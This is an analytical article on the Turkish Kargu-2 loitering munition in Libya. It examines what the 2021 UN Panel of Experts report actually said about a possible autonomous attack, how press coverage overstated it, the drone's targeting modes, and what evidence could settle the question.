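# The Kargu-2 drone in Libya and the 2021 UN Panel of Experts report

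## The fighting around Tripoli and what the UN report says

The Kargu-2 is a small armed drone made by the Turkish company STM. It became widely known in 2021 because of two sentences in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a long UN account of how foreign states had broken the arms embargo on that country. The Panel wrote that during the fighting of 2020 armed drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a radio link to an operator.

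The story reached the general press in late May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that a drone able to pick its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya. "If confirmed", this would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon that relies on machine learning. Diplomats and campaigners had argued for about a decade over weapons that choose whom to strike, mostly as a future danger, and this looked like a real case. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* did much to spread the story, had used the conditional phrase "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack". Connecticut Public (2021) quoted that line and pointed out that the Panel had not explicitly said that the weapons killed anyone. STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's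 *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

### The war for Tripoli

The Government of National Accord (GNA), which was based in Tripoli, recognized by the UN and backed by Turkey, was fighting Khalifa Haftar's armed groups for control of western Libya. Haftar's groups were strongest in the east and attacked Tripoli on 4 April 2019. He called them the Libyan National Army, but the Panel preferred "Haftar Affiliated Forces" (HAF).

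According to the Panel, the ground war had reached a stalemate by the end of 2019. Haftar's forces held the roads into Tripoli and had air superiority over most of the country, using fighter jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong II armed drones. The GNA could respond in the air only with the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish unmanned combat aerial vehicle (a reusable armed drone that fires missiles and returns to base). The TB2s were exposed on the ground at Tripoli and Misrata airports, and in flight they were easily shot down by the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar.

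Turkey then intervened on a much larger scale. It signed a security and military cooperation agreement with the GNA on 27 November 2019, and soon afterwards sent military advisers, short-range anti-aircraft guns, Hawk missile batteries to protect the two airports, and frigates to defend the coast against aircraft. Haftar's forces lost their air advantage early in 2020. On 27 March the GNA's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm. Supported by Turkish howitzers and rocket launchers, GNA forces broke out of Tripoli, retook the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital by early June. In July the front line lay far to the east, around Sirte and Jufrah. The two sides signed a ceasefire in October.

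The Kargu-2 appeared at some point during that retreat. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area for a target, then dives into it and explodes. A June 2021 article by James Vincent of *The Verge*, included in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gave the Israeli Harpy as the classic example. The Harpy was developed in the 1980s to circle for up to nine hours, detect the radar of an air defence battery and dive onto whatever was transmitting.

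An operator normally controls a drone through a data link, a radio connection that sends pictures to the operator and commands to the drone. While the link works, a person can look at a particular target and decide whether to strike it, which is what operator approval means here. But a weapon can fly without a link and still attack only what a person chose. For example, a soldier can pick out a tank and launch a self-guiding missile that needs no further connection, which is usually called "fire and forget". A lethal autonomous weapons system also selects its own targets. In an August 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" after someone switches them on. They react to whatever matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target.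 The person who launches such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and it is disputed whether loitering munitions qualify. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told Vincent that some people apply the term to them and others just call them loitering munitions.

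### The Panel and its methods

The Security Council created the Panel under resolution 1973 of 2011 to monitor the sanctions on Libya, not to settle that dispute. The sanctions consist of an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a travel ban. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the Panel again found continuous breaches of the embargo in its latest annual report, with Turkey among the states responsible.

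Six experts signed the report of 8 March 2021. It runs to 548 pages and covers the period from 25 October 2019 to 24 January 2021, with chapters on weapons, armed groups, migrant detention, oil smuggling and frozen funds. The pandemic restricted travel, but the Panel visited Libya in late November 2020, some months after the retreat from Tripoli. The Panel complained that Turkey, which had supplied the GNA, had either not answered its questions about arms trafficking and supply chains or had answered without detail. It made the same complaint about Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

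The experts said they had kept to "the highest achievable standard of proof". This meant genuine documents, concrete evidence and their own on-site observations where possible, and several independent sources where not. They would use social media material as evidence only if they could corroborate it, and would adopt a disputed text only if five of the six experts agreed. The Panel had a stricter procedure for reporting abuses and breaches of the laws of war. To report the use of explosive weapons against civilians, for example, it required at least three types of source from a list that included eyewitnesses, technical imagery and other organisations' investigations, as well as death certificates if there were fewer than ten dead. That procedure did not apply to the passage on the Kargu-2, which comes under the arms embargo and describes attacks on an armed force.

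### Paragraph 63

The two sentences appear in a subsection on how breaches of the embargo had changed the war. The Panel was making a case about Turkish equipment in general, and it covered frigates, anti-aircraft guns, surveillance drones, howitzers and rocket launchers before the Kargu-2. It wrote that "logistics convoys and retreating HAF" had been "hunted down and remotely engaged". The targets therefore included vehicles and their loads as well as soldiers.

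"Engaged" is the military word for attacked, and it doesn't imply that the target was hit. "Remotely" is more ambiguous. It could mean that somebody was steering the weapons from a distance, which would count against an autonomous attack, or only that the attackers were far away. The second meaning is more likely, because the report elsewhere uses "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" for drones in general. The word is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the attack was autonomous.

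The sentence then lists the attackers as "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Panel evidently believed that both types had taken part, because paragraph 64 describes "continual harassment" from both and joins them with "and". But the "or" here means that the sentence would strictly still be true if TB2s had done all the hunting. The passage therefore can't be used to attribute any particular attack on a convoy or a retreating unit to a Kargu-2.

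The phrase "such as" makes the Kargu-2 an example of a lethal autonomous weapons system, but the words that follow, "and other loitering munitions", can be read in two ways. Either the Panel counted loitering munitions in general as lethal autonomous weapons systems, or it was adding them as a further group of attackers. Its list of abbreviations spells out both terms without defining them, and its table of arms transfers calls the Kargu-2 simply a "loitering munition". The Panel also recorded other loitering munitions in Libya. It listed a Harpy among the transfers to GNA forces, without naming a state as the supplier, and a Warmate among the weapons whose suppliers and users it had not identified.

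The second sentence is the most important. It describes the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", meaning a data link to their operator. "Programmed" is stronger than "able" because it suggests that somebody had set the weapons up to work this way, and it is the best support in the text for the reading that spread through the press. But software that a manufacturer installs on every drone is also programming, and the Panel did not explain whether it meant the product or the settings for a particular flight. It also did not say how it knew. It could have relied on a recovered drone, an operator's account or a sales brochure, which would differ greatly in strength as evidence.

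The Panel said that the drones had been set up to work offline, but as Vincent pointed out in 2021, it is unclear whether they were offline when they attacked. A drone that can finish its attack alone may still be sending pictures to an operator who has approved the target.

The sentence ends with the words "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Without "find", the description would fit many ordinary guided missiles, which also need no link after launch. By including it, the Panel was saying that the weapon could look for its own target, which brings it within the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon. But "capability" refers only to what the weapon could do. In the two sentences together, the Panel reported that weapons of this class were in the fighting and that they could search and attack alone. It did not say that they had done so, though its choice of words invites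 that conclusion. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, is worded more carefully than most accounts and refers to a "possible use" of such systems.

### Paragraph 64 and the word "casualties"

In the next paragraph the Panel said that Haftar's forces had neither the training nor the motivation to defend themselves against the new weapons and "usually retreated in disarray". It added that the two types of drone were "proving to be a highly effective combination" against the Pantsir air defence systems, so at least some of the autonomous weapons' targets were valuable machines. A Harpy would suit that work better than most weapons because it homes in on radar, but the Panel did not say which loitering munition had attacked the Pantsirs.

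"These suffered significant casualties", the Panel wrote, "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", that is, when the crews tracked aircraft by camera and kept the radar off. "These" must be the Pantsirs, because only they can be "used" in such a role. Vincent nevertheless took the casualties to be those of Haftar's forces as a whole. The same reading appears in the official French version, UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), where the forces themselves lose a large number of fighters ("un grand nombre de combattants"). Men may well have died with the Pantsirs, but in the English original "casualties" refers to the air defence systems, which two kinds of drone had attacked between them.

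The French text also makes the sentence about data links stronger, replacing the English "capability" with a statement that the weapons really were in a mode of automatic self-guidance ("en mode d'autoguidage automatique"). A reader who had only this version would think the Panel had established how the drones were operating. But the French text is not a reliable guide to what the experts meant. One paragraph later, it says the GNA deployed MiG-29 and Su-24 aircraft, which the Panel's own table lists as Russian transfers to Haftar's forces.

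### What the passage rests on

The Panel gave no date or place for any attack by the Kargu-2, and it did not say which unit was attacked, how many drones were used or whether anyone was killed or wounded. It was much more exact about other events when it had the evidence. It wrote that at about 10 p.m. on 3 June 2020 explosions in Qasr Bin Ghashir, south of Tripoli, killed 17 civilians, nine of them from one family, and it said that its images were too coarse to identify the weapon. It also traced the *Bana*, a ship that carried Turkish howitzers to Tripoli, and gave the minute when the crew switched off the tracking signal.

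The two sentences also have no footnote. Earlier in paragraph 63, a footnote supports the announcement of the offensive, and the sentence immediately after the two has a footnote citing a confidential source for the jamming of Haftar's drones. The only reference between those footnotes is to annex 30. The subsection heading has a general note listing confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, the Panel's own continuing analysis, "social media commentary", and policy papers from the PRIO Cyprus Centre and the Middle East Institute. The claim about programming could have come from any of these. It deserves a good deal of trust if it came from a military source with direct knowledge, but much less if it came from commentary. The Panel's rule on corroborating social media offers some reassurance, but readers cannot check how the experts applied it here.

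The Panel was much more definite about the transfer of the drone. Its table of weapons sent to GNA forces in breach of the embargo has a row for the "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", with the date 27 May 2020, Turkey as the responsible state, a reference to annex 30 and no remarks. Another row has the remark ">80 per cent confidence level based on wreckage imagery", which is easy to attach to the wrong weapon in copies of the English text that have lost the table's layout. The French version keeps the rows apart and puts the remark beside the Anka, a Turkish unmanned combat aerial vehicle. That agrees with paragraph 63, where the Panel wrote that Ankas were only "probably" present. The Panel expressed no such doubt there about the Kargu-2, but it did not cite any wreckage of one either.

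Annex 30 is a single page, page 148 of the English edition, with an image under the title "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". It is one of a series of pages on Turkish and Russian equipment, which the Panel introduced as giving "the details and evidence of the major violations". The violation in this case was the delivery of the weapon to Libya, so the annex would support the finding against Turkey even if the drone had never been used.

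### When it happened

Many accounts date the attack to March 2020. Vincent, for example, wrote of an offensive near Tripoli that month. The month comes from the opening of paragraph 63, where the Panel wrote that Serraj announced Operation Peace Storm on 27 March. The Panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "subsequently" hunted, but gave no date. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses the vaguer "last spring", which is safer. But it also describes a single strike on one retreating column, while the Panel gave only a general description and reported no such event.

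The table's "Date identified" column gives 27 May 2020 for the Kargu-2. That is when the drone came to the Panel's attention, and it may have reached Libya days or weeks earlier. Haftar's forces retreated more than once, losing the coastal towns of Sabratha and Surman on 13 April, leaving the Watiya air base on 18 May, and giving up Qasr Bin Ghashir and Tarhuna in early June. If the drone arrived shortly before the Panel identified it, the retreats of late May and June fit best, and those of April came too soon. If it had been in the country unnoticed since the spring, it could have been used during any of them. The Panel did not link the Kargu-2 to any of these places, and nothing in its report indicates that the drone was flying in March.

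## How the Kargu-2 finds and strikes a target

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter, a small helicopter with four rotors, that one soldier can carry folded up and launch in less than a minute. STM's *KARGU* product page lists a take-off weight of 7.7 kg including the warhead, an endurance of 30 minutes and a cruising speed of 72 km/h. The range is 10 km with an external antenna and 6.5 km with the antenna built into the ground control station.

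Those are current figures. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), which reproduces STM's description from a few months after the fighting around Tripoli, lists a weight of about 7 kg and a range of only 5 km. But Forbes gave six miles (about 10 km) in the same year, according to Turkish Minute, so it is unclear how far away an operator in Libya could have been. The limit comes from the radio, not the battery, since STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, an undated brochure that seems to be from 2021, lists it as "communication range". On paper the drone could cover 36 km in half an hour, so one that needed no data link could fly well beyond its advertised range.

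The drone carries a daylight camera with 10x zoom and a thermal camera for night use, and the operator watches the picture on a touch screen. The usual warhead weighs 1.4 kg and scatters 840 fragments. Trade publications listed anti-armour versions before 2024, but according to *ADEX 2024* (Binnie, 2024), only the anti-personnel warhead was available until that year. If so, the drones in Libya were mainly suited to attacking people and unarmoured vehicles.

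### The steps of an attack

An attack begins when a soldier unfolds the drone's rotors and uses a handheld control unit to order it to take off. *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise* (Binnie, 2024) describes an army video that shows these steps, although the footage has a jump around the moment of the strike.

Once the operator enters a destination, the drone can fly itself there by satellite navigation, which needs no data link. STM also offers software called KERKES, which estimates the drone's position from landmarks when GPS is unavailable. STM advertises it for missions without radio contact as well. Nothing indicates that the drones in Libya had KERKES.

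Once the drone is over the area, the operator normally looks for a target by pointing the camera and watching live video. This part of the attack depends most on the data link. Software on the drone can also search for targets. It first detects an object by locating it in the picture, then classifies it by assigning it to a category such as "person" or "vehicle". Such software learns its categories from labelled example pictures and attaches a score to each prediction. In 2020 STM listed "embedded and real-time object tracking, detection and classification" among the drone's functions. "Embedded" means that the software runs on the drone's own computer, so the drone could recognise a truck without the data link.

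After the drone recognises a truck, an operator or the software still has to decide whether to attack it. STM states on its product page that the operator fully performs the strike, in line with what it calls the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". To do this, the operator needs the drone's video, which depends on the link. But software could also choose by a simple rule, such as attacking the vehicle with the highest score. Such a rule would be a small addition to a drone that can already detect, classify and track, so it is hard to tell from a list of functions whether the Kargu-2 could attack without an operator.

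During the dive, tracking software, also on board, follows the chosen object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. STM's latest *KARGU* brochure lists a top attack speed of 150 km/h, at which a dive from 500 metres takes about 12 seconds. The operator can still abort the attack and bring the drone home, but only if the link to the drone is working.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) found that manufacturers of most loitering munitions say the operator authorises the strike, monitors the weapon over a two-way link and aborts if the situation changes. If the link fails after the operator has approved a target, the drone can still hit it, but nobody can abort the strike if, say, a family car pulls up beside the target.

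### One convoy, three settings

If a column of trucks carrying Haftar's fighters away from Tripoli passes about 5 km from a GNA soldier with a Kargu-2, the drone needs just over four minutes to cover that distance.

With operator lock-on, the soldier sends the drone to the road, sees the column on the screen and selects one truck. The drone then tracks that truck as it dives. The link has to work until the soldier selects the truck, but the drone can finish the attack without it, a capability known as fire and forget. Turkish Minute, summarising Forbes, described something close to this as the drone's standard mode. UNIDIR compared drones that only lock on and track to heat-seeking missiles, which it did not consider truly autonomous.

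In a coordinate attack, the soldier enters a position, and the drone flies there and dives. It needs no link to the soldier after launch, but it doesn't search for a target. Trucks driving at 40 km/h would have moved almost 3 km by the time it arrived, so this works only against vehicles that have stopped. The drone would hit whatever was at that position, which might be a civilian car or an empty road.

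For an area search, the soldier marks out a stretch of road, sets the category "vehicle" and launches the drone. The drone flies along the road and attacks the first object that matches the category closely enough. It needs no data link to the soldier, and it can attack a moving column whose exact position nobody knows. Only an area search fits the Panel's phrase "fire, forget and find", because the drone finds a target the soldier has never seen.

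The Harpy has long been able to do this with radar signals, and Bode and Watts note that many people regard it as an autonomous weapon for that reason. Identifying a truck with a camera is harder than identifying an air defence radar by its signals, because many other things look like a truck and few transmit like such a radar.

In any of these settings, a drone can finish its attack without a link. Evidence that a Kargu-2 had lost or switched off its link would therefore not be enough to show that it had chosen its own target.

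### What STM claimed and what it showed

STM's advertising before 2021 gave some reason to think that the drone could do an area search. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) reported at the launch that the drone worked "in autonomous or manual modes to neutralize threats". MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), a copy of STM's text, says that image processing and machine learning help it respond to targets and gives "vehicle, person etc." as examples. By 2020 the list of functions included an "autonomous and precise hit". But these descriptions do not define the autonomous mode, which could have meant that the drone selected its targets or only that it flew and dived by itself once a person had chosen one.

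Murat İkinci, then STM's chief executive, made the boldest claim. Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* (2019) reports him saying that all the drones in a squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition, which would imply that a Kargu could look for a particular person. But the article is not a good source for technical details. It also quotes İkinci as putting the weight at "less than 70 kilograms" and the range at 15 km, and it credits 30 of the drones with being able to destroy an entire brigade and a warship.

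*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) says only that STM was "reportedly developing" facial recognition software. But *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a working feature that can identify and target people without an operator. The trade publication Airforce Technology similarly exaggerated STM's claim that soldiers could eliminate threats without entering risky areas, writing that they could destroy targets "without human intervention".

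STM's promotional films showed less than its advertising promised. In one from August 2020, an operator selects the target and starts the attack, and the drone only performs the dive. The drone does more in a film from April 2018. As Watts and Bode describe it, the attack starts from target coordinates, and detection software then identifies a stationary pick-up truck, which the drone attacks. This is a coordinate attack in which the software does some of the target-finding at the end. If the software would have accepted any pick-up near that point, the attack was in effect a search of a very small area. The film can't settle this because it shows only one truck and one successful attack.

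### Changes since 2021

STM changed its wording after the UN report came out. Watts and Bode found that its newer material no longer mentioned "machine learning algorithms" or "autonomous and manual modes" for the Kargu-2, and that a July 2021 press release limited the drone's autonomy to "navigational purposes only". But the new wording doesn't show that STM removed anything from the drone. The brochure in which STM assigned the whole strike to the operator still listed an "Automatic Target Recognition System" of the company's own design. As of 2026, the product page still lists a target recognition system.

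STM now advertises more functions, including a radio seeker that picks up transmissions from air defence systems or the controllers of enemy drones. The brochure from about 2021 lists "Automatic Target Selection" for the seeker, a feature that would make the Kargu similar to the Harpy. In the latest brochure, STM writes that the drone detects transmitters autonomously but attacks them "under man-in-the-loop control". The product page still describes the seeker's integration as ongoing.

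The larger change is swarming, which Forbes treated in 2020 as a forthcoming addition. In July 2025, STM released a film in which six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of personnel, divide themselves up according to their warheads, and dive (STM, 2025). STM does not mention any decision by an operator in its description of the film. STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026) reports a January test near Ankara in which one operator controlled 20 armed Kargus. The drones flew to the area, split themselves into groups for three targets, and attacked together when the operator gave one command.

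That command was a form of operator approval, but a weak one if it covered 20 drones and three targets at once. STM calls the targets "designated" without explaining who designated them or how closely the operator had looked. STM's *Swarm Technologies* presents it as an advantage that the operator no longer has to watch the video from every drone, because the software scans the area and raises an alert only for possible threats. The operator then judges what the software flags and may never see what it missed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human-in-the-loop" increasingly describes a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. The swarm tests illustrate how that could happen, but they are poor evidence about the drones of 2020.

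STM's *KARGUFPV Kamikaze UAV* describes a newer variant that the operator steers by live video, with an optional fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the operator can stay in control where a drone that relies on radio would lose its link.

### How recognition fails

In an area search, the result depends on the classifier, the software that assigns objects to categories. UNIDIR expected drones like the Kargu-2 to fail constantly in surroundings as complex as Libya's. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, but there are good reasons for it.

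A classifier works best on pictures similar to those it was trained on. Smoke and dust hide the outlines it relies on, and heat from a burning vehicle can obscure other objects in a thermal image. Software trained mostly on ground-level pictures may not recognise a truck from above, where it looks like little more than a rectangle. The truck's shape in the image also keeps changing as the drone dives. A person who is lying down, carrying a load or wearing loose clothing may not match the pattern for "person", especially if they fill only a few pixels. The software can miss a truck or mistake a shed for one.

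Telling fighters from civilians is harder still. The target categories STM has made public are very broad. Its chief executive spoke in 2021 of telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, and a Turkish-language STM brochure describes a swarm that selects the right drone depending on whether the target is a person or a vehicle. Software that always recognized people correctly could still attack a civilian. Recognizing uniforms might help, but not where fighters wear ordinary clothes, and a fighter trying to surrender may still be in uniform.

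Military vehicles can also be hard to tell from civilian ones. The United Nations (2021) report lists a ship carrying more than 600 civilian four-wheel-drives intended for Haftar's forces to use as "technicals", light trucks with weapons fitted later. From the air, a technical with its gun covered looks the same as a trader's pick-up.

Even a good classifier can make many mistakes when most of the traffic is civilian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are military. If the software recognises 9 of the military vehicles but also mistakes 5 per cent of the civilian ones (4 or 5 vehicles) for military, about a third of its possible targets are civilian. On a road with only military traffic, the same software would make no such mistakes. A single error rate would therefore be of little use without a description of the test conditions.

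Nobody has published an error rate for the Kargu-2's target recognition. Watts and Bode found no documentation of how it performs, though they worked from brochures, press reports and social media and didn't see any tests. Measuring the error rate would require running the software on many scenes with known contents, including civilians and bad weather, and counting the targets it missed and anything it wrongly accepted as a target. STM has published hits on designated targets at a firing range, but these measure how well the drones dive. Even a proper test of the 2026 software wouldn't give the error rate of the drones in Libya, because STM has since upgraded the Kargu-2.

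## What happened in Libya: the competing accounts and the evidence

The passage on the Kargu-2 went unnoticed for about two months after the UN published the Panel's report in March 2021. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher then at the University of Maryland, drew attention to it in May with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* (2021). The question in the headline was followed by "Quite possibly", but the summary below it used the weaker phrase "may have been used". New Scientist also reported on the passage that month, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021).

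### How the claim hardened

Other outlets soon dropped the conditional wording. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, which took its headline and text from CNET, presented the attack as a finding of the UN report. CNET also shortened the Panel's key sentence to say that the retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Panel had named unmanned combat aerial vehicles first, as the other possible attackers, and omitting them left the attack attributed to autonomous weapons alone. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots cut the same words in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, though it marked the gap with an ellipsis. It also wrote that the report "has revealed" the use of autonomous weapons.

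Business Insider reported in a headline, which EurAsian Times reproduced from a WikiLeaks post of 1 June, that a "rogue killer drone" had hunted down "a human target without being instructed to". The Panel had written about convoys and retreating forces, not one person. "Rogue" also means nearly the opposite of the Panel's phrase "programmed to attack". A soldier who sets a drone to find and attack vehicles on a road has given it an instruction, even if nobody chooses which vehicle it attacks.

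Some coverage also added a death and a date to the story. Military Africa (2021) reported that the drone killed "one of Haftar's soldiers". Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* said that, according to the UN, the drone had killed someone on 27 March 2020, but that is only the day the GNA announced its offensive.

More careful journalists made smaller mistakes. Steve Trimble, in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, wrote that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. The footnote is attached to the sentence after that claim, which is about jamming, and nothing in the text indicates that it also covers the earlier sentences. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* said the Panel had stated that the drones were programmed in "autonomous mode", a phrase that isn't in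 the passage.

Some reporters then used the Panel's wording to describe how the drone works. Axios quoted the "fire, forget and find" line to explain the Kargu, and Al-Monitor wrote, in nearly the Panel's words, that the drone could be programmed to attack without data connectivity. Such descriptions can look like independent confirmation of what the Panel wrote, but they may only repeat it.

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations soon objected in The New York Times that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it, or what effect it had on the fighting. She also thought the case was nothing new, since several armies had already used loitering munitions and several manufacturers claimed theirs could act autonomously. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 was "open to being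 used in an autonomous way" but saw no proof that anyone had used it that way. James Vincent pointed out in *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* (The Verge, 3 June) that the Panel had not said outright that unsupervised robots killed people.

Kallenborn largely agreed about what evidence was missing, telling The New York Times that the drone had clearly been in the conflict, but it was unclear whether it had been allowed to select its own target or had harmed anyone while doing so. He still thought the Panel's text "heavily implies" that it had. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he reduced the dispute to whether an operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people.

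The story kept circulating after these corrections. Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* included both Franke's and McDonald's doubts, but its headline reflected neither. A year later, in May 2022, Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* repeated that the drone had "reportedly attacked a soldier" without a command, in an item about the drone's strong sales.

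### The Turkish replies

STM did not respond to The New York Times, but its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, later spoke to Nikkei Asia. According to EurAsian Times' account of the interview, he said that an attack depends on "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel at any time before the strike. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. "Autonomous technologies are advancing so fast, but we are not there yet", he said. He added that STM believed a human should be in the loop for ethical reasons.

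İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he complained of an attempt to make people believe that Turkish drones hit targets indiscriminately. He said the Turkish Armed Forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engaged a target they could not identify with complete certainty. But he also said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

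That is hard to reconcile with Güleryüz's "we are not there yet", unless Demir meant something Turkey could develop rather than something the Kargu-2 could already do. Demir also said the flight to the target was under human control, while Güleryüz listed navigation among the drone's autonomous functions. Both statements could be true if a person supervises a drone that steers itself. The denials agree only that a person orders the strike.

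Neither man is an ideal witness even on that. Güleryüz knows what STM built, but not necessarily what a soldier did with it near Tripoli. His company also had to reassure some foreign customers and impress others. It had advertised an autonomous mode before the UN report, and The Standard's *Robot wars may have started* says STM claims that Kargu drones can select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode. Demir's answer was about the Turkish army's procedures, and he did not say who was flying the drones. If Libyan fighters were, those procedures may not have applied to them.

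Unnamed Turkish military sources gave the most informative reply, in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*. They confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in combat in Libya "on multiple occasions" but denied that the drones had been allowed to select and hit targets using artificial intelligence. They said that the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

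This account's claim that the drones fought in Libya deserves more weight than its claim about operators. Admitting that the drones had fought there was awkward for Turkey, because sending them had broken the arms embargo, so the sources had little reason to invent it. The admission also supports the Panel on a point for which it published no wreckage evidence. The claim about operators served Turkey's interests, and nobody can check how the sources knew it. They may have seen the operations themselves or only known the rules, which soldiers don't always follow during a pursuit.

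Turkey could have answered earlier, when the Panel asked about arms supplies, but gave little or no information. The United Nations report does not show whether any of the Panel's letters asked how the Kargu-2 was operated. Turkey's silence therefore counts against it on the embargo but is not evidence of an autonomous attack.

### Proving the operating mode

A recovered Kargu-2 would prove that the drone had been in Libya. Its serial number might help investigators trace the shipment, and the remains of the warhead would show whether it had exploded. None of this would reveal the operating mode, because a soldier can use the same drone and software to attack a target the operator has locked on to or to search an area for targets. Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

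Investigators can learn more from fragments of other weapons. After the air strike on the Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020, a committee of the GNA's general staff collected fragments and identified a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese-made laser-guided missile. The United Nations report reproduces the committee's findings. The missile follows a laser that someone points at the target, so investigators can infer much from the type about how the attackers aimed it. How a Kargu-2 was aimed depends on a setting, and an explosion may destroy the memory that stored it.

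Witnesses on the ground would not have known whether a person or the drone's software had chosen the target. In both cases, someone in the convoy would have seen a small quadcopter arrive and dive at a truck. UNIDIR made this point in 2021 and added that even examining the inside of such a weapon won't always show what it can do. A nearby radio monitoring team might have noticed whether the drone was transmitting, but that alone wouldn't show who or what had chosen the target.

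The best evidence would be the system's own records. The mission settings would show whether the soldier had entered a coordinate, or an area and a category of target. Onboard memory, if it survived, might hold the images the software had processed, the objects it had detected and the time when it selected one of them. The data link logs would show whether the ground control unit was connected at that time and whether it sent an attack command. These records would distinguish a drone that chose a truck with no command after launch from one that waited for an operator to press a button.

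Such logs are more likely to be found in the control unit, since it stays with the soldier while the drone blows itself up. An investigator would need to match the logs to a particular attack and, because the units belonged to one side in the war, make sure that nobody had altered them. The operator's testimony would help establish what logs don't capture, such as the orders and how long anyone looked at the screen before approving. To prove that the attack killed someone, the investigator would also need evidence from where the drone struck. No such records from Libya are known to have become public.

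### Four accounts of the attacks

In the most dramatic account, a Kargu-2 selected people by itself and killed them. The Panel's words "hunted down" and "programmed" give this some support, as does the drone's anti-personnel warhead. But nobody has identified a victim, a place or a date, and the only "casualties" in the Panel's passage are air defence systems. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in this fighting, as McDonald noted, so even a list of the dead from one of the retreats wouldn't show which weapon killed them. The account also doesn't explain why the Panel, which gave exact death tolls for other attacks, mentioned none here.

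The claim that there was an autonomous attack with no known casualties requires less evidence. The drone could have hit an empty truck, missed, or killed people whom nobody counted. The Panel's second sentence is most naturally read as describing such an attack if "programmed" refers to the settings used on real flights.

The soldiers may also have had a reason to let the drone choose its own targets. The United Nations report lists an anti-drone gun, a device for disrupting small drones, among the equipment sent to Haftar's forces, and dates it to 20 March 2020. Anyone who expects jamming would want a drone that needs no data link. But jamming is just as good a reason for an operator to choose the target, lock on early and let the drone finish the dive alone.

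This account also doesn't explain how the Panel could have learned the settings. The people under attack couldn't have known them. The Panel also had no direct engagement with Haftar's forces between July 2015 and September 2021, according to Aoun, de Ramon and colleagues' *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022). Someone on the GNA or Turkish side could have known the settings, and may have been among the Panel's confidential military sources.

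It is also possible that operators approved every strike and the Panel described this wrongly. Al-Monitor's sources, Güleryüz and Demir all support this version, and it matches the way an operator used the drone in STM's film of August 2020. The Panel could easily have made this mistake. A source might have said that the drone flew to the area by itself and could finish its attack after losing the link, and both statements would be true of a drone with operator lock-on. "Fire and forget" would then have been accurate, and the Panel's error would have been adding "find". However, all the witnesses for this account come from the accused side. For the account to be true, six experts with a demanding standard of proof must also have misunderstood what they were told or written carelessly about it.

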